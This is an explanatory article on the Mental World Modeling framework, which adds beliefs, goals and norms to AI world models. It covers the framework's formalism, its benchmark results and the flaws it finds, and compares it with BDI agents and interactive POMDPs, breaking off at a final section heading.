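# Mental World Modeling: adding beliefs and intentions to AI world models

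## What a world model is, and what this study says is missing

Mental World Modeling (MWM) is a framework for AI systems that have to predict what people will do next. The paper introduces it with a picture of a woman who left a mug on a table. While she looks away, someone moves it to a cabinet. A program that tracks only objects predicts that she will go to the cabinet, since the mug is there. A program that also tracks where she believes the mug is predicts that she will go to the table, which is what she does.

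In *Mental World Modeling* (2026), Hao Fei and Yiran Zhao propose adding social norms and people's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions to the state that an AI "world model" tracks, alongside the physical scene. Fei works at the University of Oxford, and Zhao did the work during an internship at the National University of Singapore. They posted the preprint on 29 July 2026. Fei's summary appeared on 3 August on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, and the paper ranked second on the site that day. The technology outlet The Decoder reported on the paper later that month, and gen-ai.news condensed that report in *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* (2026) on 22 August. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) had already used "mental world model" for an AI agent's representation of its users' mental states, and *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026)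 uses the abbreviation MWM for a different framework.

Fei and Zhao also built a system, MENTIS, and a test, Menti-Bench. MENTIS is a chain of prompts that takes existing language models through the framework step by step, with no extra training. Menti-Bench consists of 448 fictional scenes. Each scene comes with six possible next actions for one person, the target, and the system has to pick the most likely one.

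MENTIS averaged 87.9 on the task across eight language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with individual scores from 84.9 to 90.7. People scored 98.5 on the same task. These are F1 scores, which combine, for each option letter, how often the system is right when it picks that letter and how many of the scenes with that correct answer it identifies. Fei and Zhao average the result over the six letters. Because the correct answers are spread almost evenly across the letters, the score is close to the percentage of scenes answered correctly. Out of 448 scenes, 87.9 means roughly 394 correct, the best model's 90.7 roughly 406, and the human score roughly 441. These scores don't measure how well anyone can forecast real behaviour, because the characters are invented and a correct answer is one that matches what the dataset's authors recorded.

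### World models and their three families

A world model represents the current state of an environment and predicts how actions will change it. Most accounts trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives before it acts. Suppose a household robot has to bring the woman her mug. Without a world model, it has to learn by trial and error, but with one it can simulate reaching for the table and for the cabinet, and predict that only the second will get the mug, before it moves its arm. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls such a simulated sequence a rollout. Oh adds that the robot can reuse what it has learned about how the kitchen works, because that knowledge isn't tied to any one errand.

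There is little agreement beyond that core. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built under limited computing power. It proposes reserving the term for systems that hold an internal state, model its transitions and make testable predictions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more sceptical. A Chinese-language overview, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), reports her complaint that the term has become a stand-in for everything current AI systems lack.

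Fei and Zhao sort existing systems into three families by what they predict. One family learns compact states. A camera image of the kitchen contains many pixel values, most of them irrelevant to where the mug will end up. These models compress the image into a much smaller set of numbers, then predict the next set from the current one and an action. Dreamer, a line of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns to act by practising inside such predictions, and Dreamer 4 (2025) does all of its training there. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learns from internet video to make predictions in this compressed form, and robots can use it to plan tasks they had no examples of. In July 2026, Fei and Zhao still cited both as the recent state of this family.

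Another family generates video. Given the kitchen, such a model draws the next frames: the hand, the mug, the cabinet door closing. The paper's examples are OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which lets a user move around in a scene while the model draws it. The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), although The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI plans to bring it back. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 on 27 October, with sound, more natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini language models. Eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026). Genie 4 is still an early research model, and longer sessions still produce visible artifacts, according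 to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026).

The remaining family builds 3D scenes that a user can walk through. Marble, which Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs presented in 2025, makes them from text, images, video or a rough layout, and the user can then edit, extend and export them. Marble would produce the kitchen as a 3D scene, including the back of the cabinet and the view from under the table. It also supplies solid surfaces that a physics engine can use, but the Shanghai team point out that these surfaces are not in themselves a learned model of how things move. In July 2026, both the Shanghai team and Fei and Zhao still used Marble as the representative example of this family.

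All of these systems model the positions, shapes, motion and contact of objects. Fei and Zhao write that people appear in them as "just another kind of moving object". For example, a 3D model of an apartment can record where the kitchen is without recording who thinks the medicine is in it.

That diagnosis is plausible, but Fei and Zhao infer it from how the systems are designed. They did not test Dreamer, Genie or Marble, and the eight "world models" in their experiments are all language models prompted to act as world models. They also claim only that video models do not "by default" keep explicit variables for what someone falsely believes or privately intends. A video model trained on enough footage of people looking for their keys might well show the woman walking to the table without containing anything that could be labeled a belief. Genie 4 is harder still to assess, because its characters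 talk and a language model plans in the background. According to gen-ai.news, that planner keeps the simulation from drifting or contradicting itself, which is different from keeping a record of what each character has seen.

In an interview published by Stanford (2025), a researcher said that language models have a great deal of factual knowledge but still lack a complete or consistent model of the person they are talking to. The researcher added that an assistant needs to acknowledge a user's beliefs even when they are false.

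The physical half of world modeling is also unfinished. The mug example assumes a model that gets the objects right and only the woman wrong. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O’Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a test in which researchers from Princeton, NVIDIA and elsewhere gave seven leading world models the starting states and arm movements of real robot runs. In one run the gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed it lifting the fruit. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the position of the arm and 45.4 on the object the arm was supposed to handle. Its errors also accumulated, and its visual fidelity score fell from 53.99 over the first thirty seconds to 26.60 over complete sequences. In the kitchen, a model with this fault could show the mug in the cabinet when it had slipped and never left the table, and the woman would be right about where it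 was.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The object-only program lacks what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability.

The mug scene is a version of the false-belief task, the best-known test for theory of mind. The task goes back to work with children by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983 and by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith in 1985. The experimenter acts out a story in which an object moves while its owner is not watching, then asks the child where the owner will look for it. The test depends on the owner having a false belief, one that no longer matches the world, because a child who thinks about the woman's belief and a child who thinks only about the mug give different answers only after the mug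 has moved. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), who built a cognitive model of one agent watching another, count predicting false beliefs as essential to theory of mind.

Fei and Zhao want world models to represent more than false beliefs. The woman may know that the mug is in the cabinet and still not fetch it, because somebody is asleep in the next room or because she is waiting for an apology from whoever moved it. Her action can differ even when the kitchen is the same.

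"Where will she go?" is also an unusual question to put to a world model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Rosas, 2026) distinguishes models that predict observations from actions, models that predict actions from observations, and models of the whole interaction. Dreamer's world model is the first kind, predicting what follows from a given action. Answering the mug question means predicting the action itself. Fei and Zhao want a single framework to do both, choosing the woman's action and simulating what comes of it, though their headline score directly measures only the choice.

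### Partial observability

Neither the woman nor the robot can see everything in the kitchen. The standard mathematics for acting in that condition is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Fei and Zhao build on it. It has these parts:

- a hidden state *s*: the mug is on the table, or it is in the cabinet;
- actions *a*: walk to the table, open the cabinet, wait;
- transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*): how likely each next state *s′* is, given the present state and the action;
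- observations *o*, with probabilities P(*o* | *s*): what the agent is likely to see in each state.

The full definition adds rewards, which specify what the agent is trying to achieve. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters must be part of the state.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a probability *b*(*s*) for each possibility, which the literature calls its belief, and revises it after every action and observation:

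*b′*(*s′*) ∝ P(*o* | *s′*) · Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*), summing over the earlier states *s*.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. The woman left the mug on the table, so she starts with a belief of 1 that it is there. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone moves it to the cabinet while she looks away. Before she looks back, her belief should be 0.95 for the table and 0.05 for the cabinet. She then glances over from the door and sees no mug. Suppose the table is cluttered enough that she would overlook a mug on it one time in ten, and that she can't see a mug in the cabinet at all. Multiplying each belief by the chance of seeing no mug gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for the table and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the cabinet. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are about 0.66 and 0.34. She walks to the table, which is sensible given what she has seen. Her belief shifts to the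 cabinet only when she stands over the table and finds no mug.

In this version, the mug's location is hidden. A robot that watched the mug move knows where it is but cannot observe her 0.66 belief about its location. Fei and Zhao keep the POMDP framework and expand the hidden state to include both the mug's location and her belief.

One could object that a model doesn't need to represent her belief separately. Her belief follows from what she saw and when she looked away, so a physical model with a good memory of who was facing where already has the information it needs. Models like Dreamer do have a memory, which Oh describes as a running internal state that retains things no single observation shows. Fei and Zhao partly answer the objection by describing the mental state as a compact summary of the history that matters for later interpretation and action. That is a good reason to represent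 beliefs explicitly, but it doesn't show that prediction fails otherwise.

### The two claims

The difference matters for the first of the two claims that Fei and Zhao draw from their experiments, that explicit mental world modeling is "necessary for predicting human decisions", above all in social scenes. Their own results rule out a literal reading of this claim, because language models that simply read the story and answer, without explicit mental variables, already get more than half of the scenes right. The experiments can support the weaker claim that systems that spell out mental states predict better than systems that do not, by a margin that depends on which system they are compared with.

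Fei and Zhao's second claim is that the main bottleneck is simulating transitions, which means predicting how the present scene and the minds in it will change. If someone tells the woman "it's in the cabinet", her belief changes but the mug stays where it is. If someone quietly puts the mug back on the table, her belief stays the same but becomes true again. MENTIS has to predict the changes to both the scene and the minds for each of the six candidate actions, and Fei and Zhao say this step causes more of its remaining errors than any other.

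Neither claim concerns consciousness. Fei and Zhao describe MWM as an external, approximate simulator that does not reproduce anyone's private experience, and they warn against reading the scores as evidence that a language model has a theory of mind. Fei calls the mental states it records hypotheses, which must stay open to inspection and revision. The Shanghai team considers world models of social systems a much more speculative extension of physical ones. They add that variables such as beliefs and intentions are only partly observable, and that what counts as one may depend on a theory that others dispute. More careful inspection would not remove this difficulty. The robot cannot check the 0.66 the way it can check the cabinet for the mug.

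## Joint state, observation, action and transition in the formal framework

The robot has no way to look up the woman's belief, yet MWM writes it down as a fact about the scene, next to the location of the mug. Fei and Zhao define MWM as a framework built around an external simulator. The simulator keeps a joint state of the scene, physical and mental. From that state it works out what one chosen person, the target, can perceive and infer. When the target acts, it predicts the next joint state. One round looks like this:

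*s* → *o* → *a* → *s′*

Here *s* is the joint state, *o* the target observation, *a* the target's action and *s′* the joint state that follows. The target handles only the step from *o* to *a*. The simulator produces *o* from *s* and *s′* after the action, and it has information the target lacks. In agents like Dreamer, by contrast, the world model is part of the agent that acts. The cycle is the same however many people are in the scene. For someone alone with a map, the mental part of the state may contain only a destination and a belief about the route.

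Fei and Zhao illustrate the cycle with an example in which Alice, the target, has put a wrapped present in the closet and Bob is looking for it in the living room.

### The joint state

The joint state has two halves:

*s* = (*s*ᵖʰʸ, *s*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ)

The physical half, *s*ᵖʰʸ, contains objects, characters, the spatial and contact relations between them, and the environment. An object has a size, weight, color and position. A character has a pose, gaze, facial expression and clothes. Relations include facts such as "the cup is left of the laptop" or "person 1 blocks the door", and the environment includes the time, place, light, noise and crowding. Anything a camera or microphone could pick up belongs here, including the text on a station display, spoken words and a frown, though the anger behind the frown belongs to the mental half.

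The mental half, *s*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ, contains a mental state *m* for each person and, where needed, one for a group, such as a basketball team that believes it is losing. It also contains social relations, *R*, and the atmosphere, *α*, which might be tense or festive. Relations are either attitudes, such as one person's distrust of another, or roles, such as teacher and student. Each person's *m* has nine fields. In the right-hand column below, the belief and the goal come from Fei and Zhao's gift figure, and the identity comes from their taxonomy. The other entries are invented.

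| Symbol | Field | Possible entry for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| *id* | identity | Alice, a teacher |
| *b* | beliefs | the gift is in the closet |
| *q* | attention | watching Bob search |
| *g* | goals | keep the surprise |
| *ι* | intentions | steer Bob away from the closet |
| *e* | emotions | amused, a little nervous |
| *d* | dispositions: preferences, values, personality | likes surprises |
| *n* | norms: rules and customs | people don't spoil a present |
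| *c* | constraints: obligations and prohibitions | promised a friend not to tell Bob |

Some fields are not clearly separated. The main taxonomy gives obligations and prohibitions their own field, while the longer version in the appendix puts them under norms. This does not affect the mathematics, but two people describing the same scene could put Alice's promise in different fields.

A bigger limitation is that the fields hold plain descriptions. Fei and Zhao's example of a belief is that someone "believes the train is delayed", with no probability attached. The woman's 0.66 probability that the mug is on the table would have to become something like "thinks the mug is probably on the table". The simulator's estimate of what she thinks can also be uncertain, separately from her own uncertainty about the mug. Fei and Zhao concede that they record mental states as if someone had observed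 them.

*SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a later framework that cites MWM, keeps several versions of the joint state and gives each a probability. In its illustration, Alice asks Bob to extend a deadline. When Bob replies, the system raises the probability of the hypotheses about his state of mind under which that reply was more likely. MWM as Fei and Zhao formulate it uses a single joint state, so it has no alternative version if that state is wrong about Bob.

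### What the target observes

The simulator turns the joint state into the target observation with a function Ω, which also has two parts:

*o* = (Ωᵖʰʸ(*s*ᵖʰʸ; *κ*), Ωᵐᵉⁿᵗ(*s*ᵖʰʸ, *s*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ; *ρ*))

The first part is the physical observation, *o*ᵖʰʸ. It depends on *κ*, the target's perceptual access, which covers her location, line of sight, hearing range and available senses. Alice can see Bob rummaging through the living room. Fei and Zhao's figure also lists the gift in the closet as something she physically observes. But if the closet is shut, she can't see the gift, and since Ωᵖʰʸ takes no input from her memory, that entry strictly belongs among her beliefs.

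The second part is the mental observation, *o*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ. It contains what the target knows of her own mind and what she infers about other people's. The symbol *ρ* stands for her social and cognitive perspective, which includes her role, her earlier beliefs, her relationships, her awareness of norms and her capacity for theory of mind. Alice's first-order inference is that Bob still doesn't know where the gift is. A second-order inference would be about what Bob thinks she thinks, for example that Bob takes her to be on his side. Fei and Zhao write the first-order inference as a draw from a distribution *Q*:

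*m̂*(Bob) ~ *Q*(*m*(Bob) | *o*ᵖʰʸ, *m*(Alice), *R*, *α*)

The hat marks a guess. Alice's guess about Bob's mind depends on what she perceives, her own mental state, the social relations and the atmosphere, and it can be wrong. Fei and Zhao give an example in which Alice and Bob both see Jack crying but form different mental observations. Alice may infer disappointment if she knows that Jack expected a prize, and Bob may infer relief if he knows that someone has just rescued Jack from danger.

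The last two inputs, *R* and *α*, pose a problem because they are the true relations and the true atmosphere, taken directly from the joint state. If Bob secretly distrusts Alice, his distrust is one of the attitudes in *R*, so her guess about him would draw on a fact she has no way of knowing. Using only what Alice believes about their relationship would avoid this, and her beliefs are already in the formula as part of *m*(Alice).

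### Actions, and one full loop

Alice decides to send Bob to the wrong room. She speaks to him and points toward the kitchen. Fei and Zhao split an action like this into two components:

*a* = (*a*ᵖʰʸ, *a*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ)

The physical component, *a*ᵖʰʸ, is the sound of her words and the movement of her arm, which carry the meaning. The mental component, *a*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ, is that meaning, here the decision to redirect his search. The two are aspects of one act. Similar physical actions can carry different meanings, as when "leave now" is an order or a joke, or handing over a cup is an apology or a trick. Someone can also express one intention in several ways, such as comforting a friend by speaking, gesturing or moving closer.

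Alice chooses her action from a distribution Π that depends only on what she observes, *a* ~ Π(· | *o*). Fei and Zhao split that distribution with the chain rule of probability:

Π(*a*ᵖʰʸ, *a*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ | *o*) = Π(*a*ᵖʰʸ | *o*) · Π(*a*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ | *a*ᵖʰʸ, *o*)

The first factor is the probability of the carrier, and the second is the probability of the meaning given that carrier. This factorization is exact for any pair of components, however closely they depend on each other. Fei and Zhao add that the opposite order would be just as valid and that neither order implies that one component comes first in Alice's head.

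Once she points, the simulator predicts the next joint state. Physically, Bob is searching the kitchen, and the gift is still in the closet. Mentally, Bob thinks the gift may be in the kitchen, and Alice thinks that he is heading the wrong way and that the surprise is safe. The simulator can then compute Alice's next observation and start another round.

Predicting Bob's next action, with him as the target in the new state, shows what the observation step is for. Alice's loop doesn't show this because her view of the scene happens to be correct. In the joint state, the gift is in the closet. If Bob acted from the joint state, he would turn around, walk to the closet and open it. But his observation contains only a kitchen and the memory of Alice pointing there, so he opens a kitchen cupboard. Fei and Zhao name three ways an observation can lead someone to a poor action: it can leave out an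 object, misread another person's intention or contain a mistaken belief. Bob's observation does all three, since he can't see the gift, takes Alice to be helping and thinks the kitchen is a promising place to look.

The formula can have Bob act on a single observation because that observation includes his own beliefs, which carry what he remembers of Alice's gesture after she has lowered her arm. In the partially observable decision problems that MWM builds on, the latest observation generally isn't enough. As *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains, an agent may need its whole history of actions and observations to choose well, but it can replace that history with a correctly updated belief without losing anything. Bob's beliefs play a similar role in MWM, though they won't summarize his past perfectly, because a real Bob forgets and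 jumps to conclusions. These imperfect beliefs are still the right ones for predicting Bob, since he can act only on what he has retained.

Sun and colleagues define an action more narrowly, as outward behavior alone: words, tone, gestures and timing. Alice's plan to mislead Bob is part of her mental state, and it affects him only if her behavior reveals it. In MWM, the plan is part of the action, and the action is used to predict everyone's next mental state. Alice's plan should directly affect her own next state, but it should affect Bob's only through what he perceives. The transition formula has no term that enforces this restriction.

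### Does the state need a mental half?

Fei and Zhao justify the joint state with a short proof, which they call Property 3.1. Take two scenes with the same physical state. In both, the mug is in the cabinet and the woman is standing by the door. The scenes differ in her mental state, because in one she saw someone move the mug and in the other she didn't. Her likely action differs too:

P(*a* | *s*ᵖʰʸ, *s*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ) ≠ P(*a* | *s*ᵖʰʸ, *s̃*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ)

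The tilde marks her mental state in the second scene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she goes to the cabinet 95 percent of the time if she saw the move and 5 percent if she didn't. A model given only the physical state receives the same input in both scenes, so it has to make the same forecast for both. That forecast can't be both 95 and 5 percent, so it is wrong for at least one of the scenes.

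A model also needs the physical state to predict what happens next. Two people can have the same desires and beliefs while one faces an open door and the other a locked one. A model that receives only their mental states has to make the same forecast for both.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a physical-only model loses. Suppose the woman always acts on her belief and misses the move in three scenes out of ten. A model that always answers "cabinet" is then right in seven. If she misses it once in a hundred scenes, the same model is right in ninety-nine. Estimating the loss requires data on how often people's beliefs don't match their surroundings.

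The proof also assumes a model that is given only the present physical state. The two scenes by the door look alike now but have different pasts, so a model that stores what happened earlier in the scene, or is given the whole story, can tell them apart.

One can rebuild the proof for such a model by supposing that the two scenes share their entire visible history but differ in the woman's mind. Perhaps she gave up coffee this morning and told nobody. The history-reading model then fails on one of the scenes, but so does MENTIS, because it never receives the true mental state and has to infer one from the same history. If *h* is the history and *f*(*h*) is the mental state a system infers from it, then the pair (*h*, *f*(*h*)) contains no information that *h* lacks. Property 3.1 therefore shows that a good prediction needs information about minds, but it leaves open whether a model must write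 that information out as separate variables.

There is now some direct evidence that neural networks can carry such information without being explicitly trained to. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) connected two simple automata, each with a hidden memory, so that each one's output became the other's input. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, only to predict the next symbol in the exchange. A linear readout of the network's internal activity recovered almost exactly what an ideal observer would believe about each automaton's memory (R² of at least 0.992). The two estimates lay in separate parts of the network's activity. When the researchers replaced one estimate with one from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to those implied by the new estimate. Some of the processes they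 tried resisted this kind of steering.

Unlike Alice and Bob, these automata have no goals, and the readout recovers the network's estimate of an automaton's memory rather than an automaton's belief about where something is. Still, the experiment shows that training on prediction alone can produce separate, usable representations of each party to an interaction.

Evidence from language models is closer to the mug example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers could separately decode the main character's belief and the true situation from the models' internal activity. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how a model gets from the story to the answer, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.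 It reports one group of components that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group that retrieves the answer. An old photograph of the kitchen differs from the current kitchen in the same way the woman's belief does, so this mechanism needn't be specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also do something specific to beliefs.

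The best argument for writing beliefs down may be that implicit beliefs are fragile. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the models' representation of the true situation is fairly stable, but their representation of another person's belief shifts with irrelevant changes to the prompt. A written belief also lets a researcher change "the gift is in the kitchen" to "the gift is in the closet" and run the scene again. Fei and Zhao propose testing future systems this way, by editing a belief or a norm and checking whether the predicted observation and the next state change with it. Only experiments can show how useful these practical advantages are.

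### The transition, and a problem with the keys

The formula for the next joint state multiplies two probabilities:

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = P(*s*ᵖʰʸ′ | *s*ᵖʰʸ, *s*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ, *a*ᵖʰʸ) · P(*s*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ′ | *s*ᵖʰʸ, *s*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ, *a*ᵖʰʸ, *a*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ)

The prime marks what comes after the action. The first factor predicts the physical outcome. It takes the previous mental state as an input because other people's goals and intentions affect where they move. It leaves out the meaning of the action, *a*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ, because an intention to comfort Bob has no physical effect until somebody speaks or steps closer. The second factor predicts the mental outcome and takes all four inputs. If Alice walks toward Bob in a dark room and tells him not to worry, his relief depends on the darkness, his earlier fear, the sound of her voice and what she means.

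Fei and Zhao say they don't assume the two dynamics are independent, because each factor depends on both halves of the old state, and in that sense the halves do influence each other. But multiplying the two factors is correct only if the physical and mental outcomes are independent of each other once the old state and the action are fixed.

Suppose Alice tosses Bob his keys. He catches them half the time. If he catches them he is pleased, and if he drops them he is embarrassed. The physical factor correctly gives a catch a probability of one half. The mental factor, which sees only the situation before the toss, correctly gives "pleased" a probability of one half. Multiplying them gives this:

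| Outcome | True probability | Probability from the product |
|---|---|---|
| Caught and pleased | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Caught and embarrassed | 0 | 1/4 |
| Dropped and pleased | 0 | 1/4 |
| Dropped and embarrassed | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Half of the predicted futures never happen. Checking the two factors separately would not reveal this error, because each is perfectly accurate by itself.

The repair is the chain rule again:

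P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = P(*s*ᵖʰʸ′ | *s*, *a*) · P(*s*ᵐᵉⁿᵗ′ | *s*ᵖʰʸ′, *s*, *a*)

The only real change is that the mental factor now depends on the physical outcome. If Bob has caught the keys, the probability that he is pleased is 1, which gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for "caught and pleased" and 1/2 × 0 = 0 for "caught and embarrassed". Sun and colleagues use this form. Their example is a button that opens a door half the time while somebody watches. The watcher's belief about the door has to match what the door did in the same sampled future, and two separate draws don't guarantee that. They add that the order of the factors doesn't imply a causal order.

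Planning researchers knew about this kind of dependence long before anyone applied it to minds. *Correlated Action Effects in Decision Theoretic Regression* (2013) represents an action as a network, with one set of variables for the world before the action and another for the world after. An arrow between two "after" variables means that the action's effects on them are correlated. According to the paper, these arrows make its planning method harder to apply, so there can be a computational reason to leave them out.

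Fei and Zhao say they chose their formula because it makes the physical and mental channels inspectable, but the chain-rule form also has two factors that can be inspected. A reader could look at the prediction for the keys first and then at the prediction for Bob's mood given that outcome, which seems, if anything, easier. Oddly, Fei and Zhao use the exact form for the two halves of an action but not for the two halves of the next state. The chain-rule form does have a drawback, because the mental prediction has to wait for the physical one and any error in the physical prediction carries over to it.

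The original formula causes no problem when the physical outcome is certain. If Bob always catches the keys, there is only one future for his mood to match. The same would be true if the joint state were complete enough to settle every outcome in advance, down to the timing of Bob's fingers. But the state that Fei and Zhao describe is less detailed. It records where Bob is, where he is looking and what he wants, all of which are compatible with either a catch or a drop. They found that MENTIS scored 6.4 points lower when it predicted the two transitions independently, but that comparison concerns the coupling through shared inputs. It doesn't test how much the mental prediction would improve if MENTIS were given the physical outcome.

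### Other people's actions

Alice is the target, but Bob acts too. Fei and Zhao handle this by averaging over everything the other people might do. With *r* for their actions, and a sum where the paper has an integral:

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *r*) · P(*r* | *s*), summing over *r*

P(*r* | *s*) is the simulator's forecast of how the other people will behave. It depends on the full joint state, but it doesn't assume that these people know all of it. The simulator first works out what each person observes, then predicts what that person would do based on that observation. If everyone acts at the same time, it multiplies the probabilities of their individual actions.

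Averaging can restore the dependence that a single product loses. Suppose Bob goes to the kitchen with probability 0.8 and otherwise opens the closet, and Alice is relieved in the first case and dismayed in the second. Averaging over Bob's two choices correctly gives 0.8 for "kitchen and relieved" and 0.2 for "closet and dismayed". The earlier product formula gives those outcomes 0.64 and 0.04, and assigns the remaining 0.32 to futures in which Alice is dismayed that Bob went to the kitchen or relieved that he found his present. The two formulas therefore disagree in a case like this, although Fei and Zhao offer the average as a more explicit version of the same transition.

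However, averaging over actions doesn't solve the problem in the keys example. Bob chooses to reach for the keys, but whether he catches them is luck, and the sum covers only actions.

P(*r* | *s*) depends on the state before Alice acts, not on her action. That is right for simultaneous moves, the case for which Fei and Zhao spell out the forecast. But in their figure of the gift scene, Bob goes to the kitchen because Alice pointed there, and both things happen within one step. If Bob acted on what he observed before she pointed, he would have no particular reason to pick the kitchen. The figure needs either two steps or a forecast of the form P(*r* | *s*, *a*), which lets the others react to what the target has just done.

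Sun and colleagues model other people's reactions by dividing each round in half. The first half predicts the immediate effect of the target's action, including what the other people notice and how it changes their minds. They respond from that intermediate state, and the second half predicts the state that results. In the gift example, Bob sees Alice point before he sets off for the kitchen. In both halves, the mental prediction takes the physical outcome as input. On SOTOPIA-Hard, a set of social scenarios for AI agents, SocialDreamer scored 4.49 for achieving the agent's goals, compared with 3.44 for direct inference. The comparison covers the whole system, including its multiple hypotheses about the current state, so the gain can't be credited to the split alone.

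## How the framework differs from earlier models of other minds

Most of the components that Fei and Zhao combine in MWM are older than the framework. Philosophers were explaining actions by beliefs and intentions in the 1980s, and by 2005 planning researchers could represent one agent's beliefs inside another agent's model of the world. What MWM adds depends on what the earlier models include in the state, whose viewpoint they represent, whether they allow an action to change somebody's mind, and whether they simulate what happens next.

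### Belief, desire and intention

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are what it wants, and its intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. Bratman argued that intentions cause actions, according to *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025). Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later formalized the theory in logic, and programmers have built many systems on it.

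*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes how such a system runs. If the household robot is a BDI agent and its camera shows an empty table, a belief revision function compares this with the robot's existing beliefs and removes "the mug is on the table". An option generator then proposes desires, perhaps to find the mug and to recharge the battery. A filter keeps the achievable desires that don't conflict with each other, and these become intentions. The robot then selects a plan for each intention. In most BDI systems, a programmer has written these plans in advance.

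MWM takes beliefs, goals and intentions from BDI as three of its nine mental fields, but in BDI they belong to the acting agent. The robot can have beliefs about the woman, but no step in the cycle infers what she can see from the door or what she will think once the robot has opened the cabinet. The robot also doesn't usually simulate alternatives, because it has a plan ready. Fei and Zhao similarly write that BDI systems usually formalize an agent's own practical reasoning.

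### Interactive POMDPs

An ordinary partially observable decision problem treats other people as noise. The 5 percent chance that somebody moves the mug was noise of this kind, a fixed number that ignores why anyone would move it. The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) set out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, a paper first published in 2005, replaces the fixed number with a model of the other person. For an agent *i* dealing with one other agent *j*, the state becomes

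*IS*ᵢ = *S* × *M*ⱼ

where *S* is the set of physical states and *M*ⱼ the set of possible models of *j*. Some of these models are crude, such as one that makes all of *j*'s actions equally likely. The "intentional" ones give *j* beliefs and preferences and assume that *j* acts rationally on them. In the kitchen, the robot could be certain that the mug is in the cabinet and also consider it likely that the woman gives the table a probability of 0.66. MWM's plain descriptions would lose that number.

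The models can be nested. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world. At level 1, it also has beliefs about the other agent's level-0 models, and so on. MWM's first-order and second-order inferences are nested in a similar way.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate their framework with a game show in which two contestants face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Each contestant can open a door, gaining 10 for the prize or losing 100 for the tiger, or pay 1 to listen for a growl, which they hear from the correct side 85 percent of the time. When either contestant opens a door, it creaks, and the other hears the creak correctly 90 percent of the time. The tiger then moves to a random side for the next round.

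Suppose a contestant with one move left has heard two growls from the left. If nobody opened a door in between, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. If the other contestant did open a door between the growls, only the second growl counts. The probability drops to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, much worse than the −1 for listening. The contestant therefore needs to estimate what the other has heard. A contestant who has heard only one growl has no good reason to open a door yet, so a faint creak at that stage is probably a mistake.

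Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent can change another agent's beliefs only by doing something the other agent observes. MWM's transition formula lacks this restriction, as Alice's plan to mislead Bob showed, so the older framework is defined more carefully on this point.

Interactive POMDPs also require a lot of computation. With *M* models at each of *l* levels, planning means solving on the order of *Mˡ* ordinary POMDPs, so ten models at three levels give about a thousand, and even one POMDP can be intractable. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work by sampling beliefs at each level instead of tracking all of them, though this doesn't help with the growing number of possible plans. MWM avoids the problem by not looking for an optimal plan. Its simulator predicts what the target will probably do from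 outside the scene, whereas an interactive POMDP represents a participant deciding what to do. But this means MWM has no guarantee of the kind Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove, for example that repeated calculation converges on a single solution.

### Inferring minds from movement

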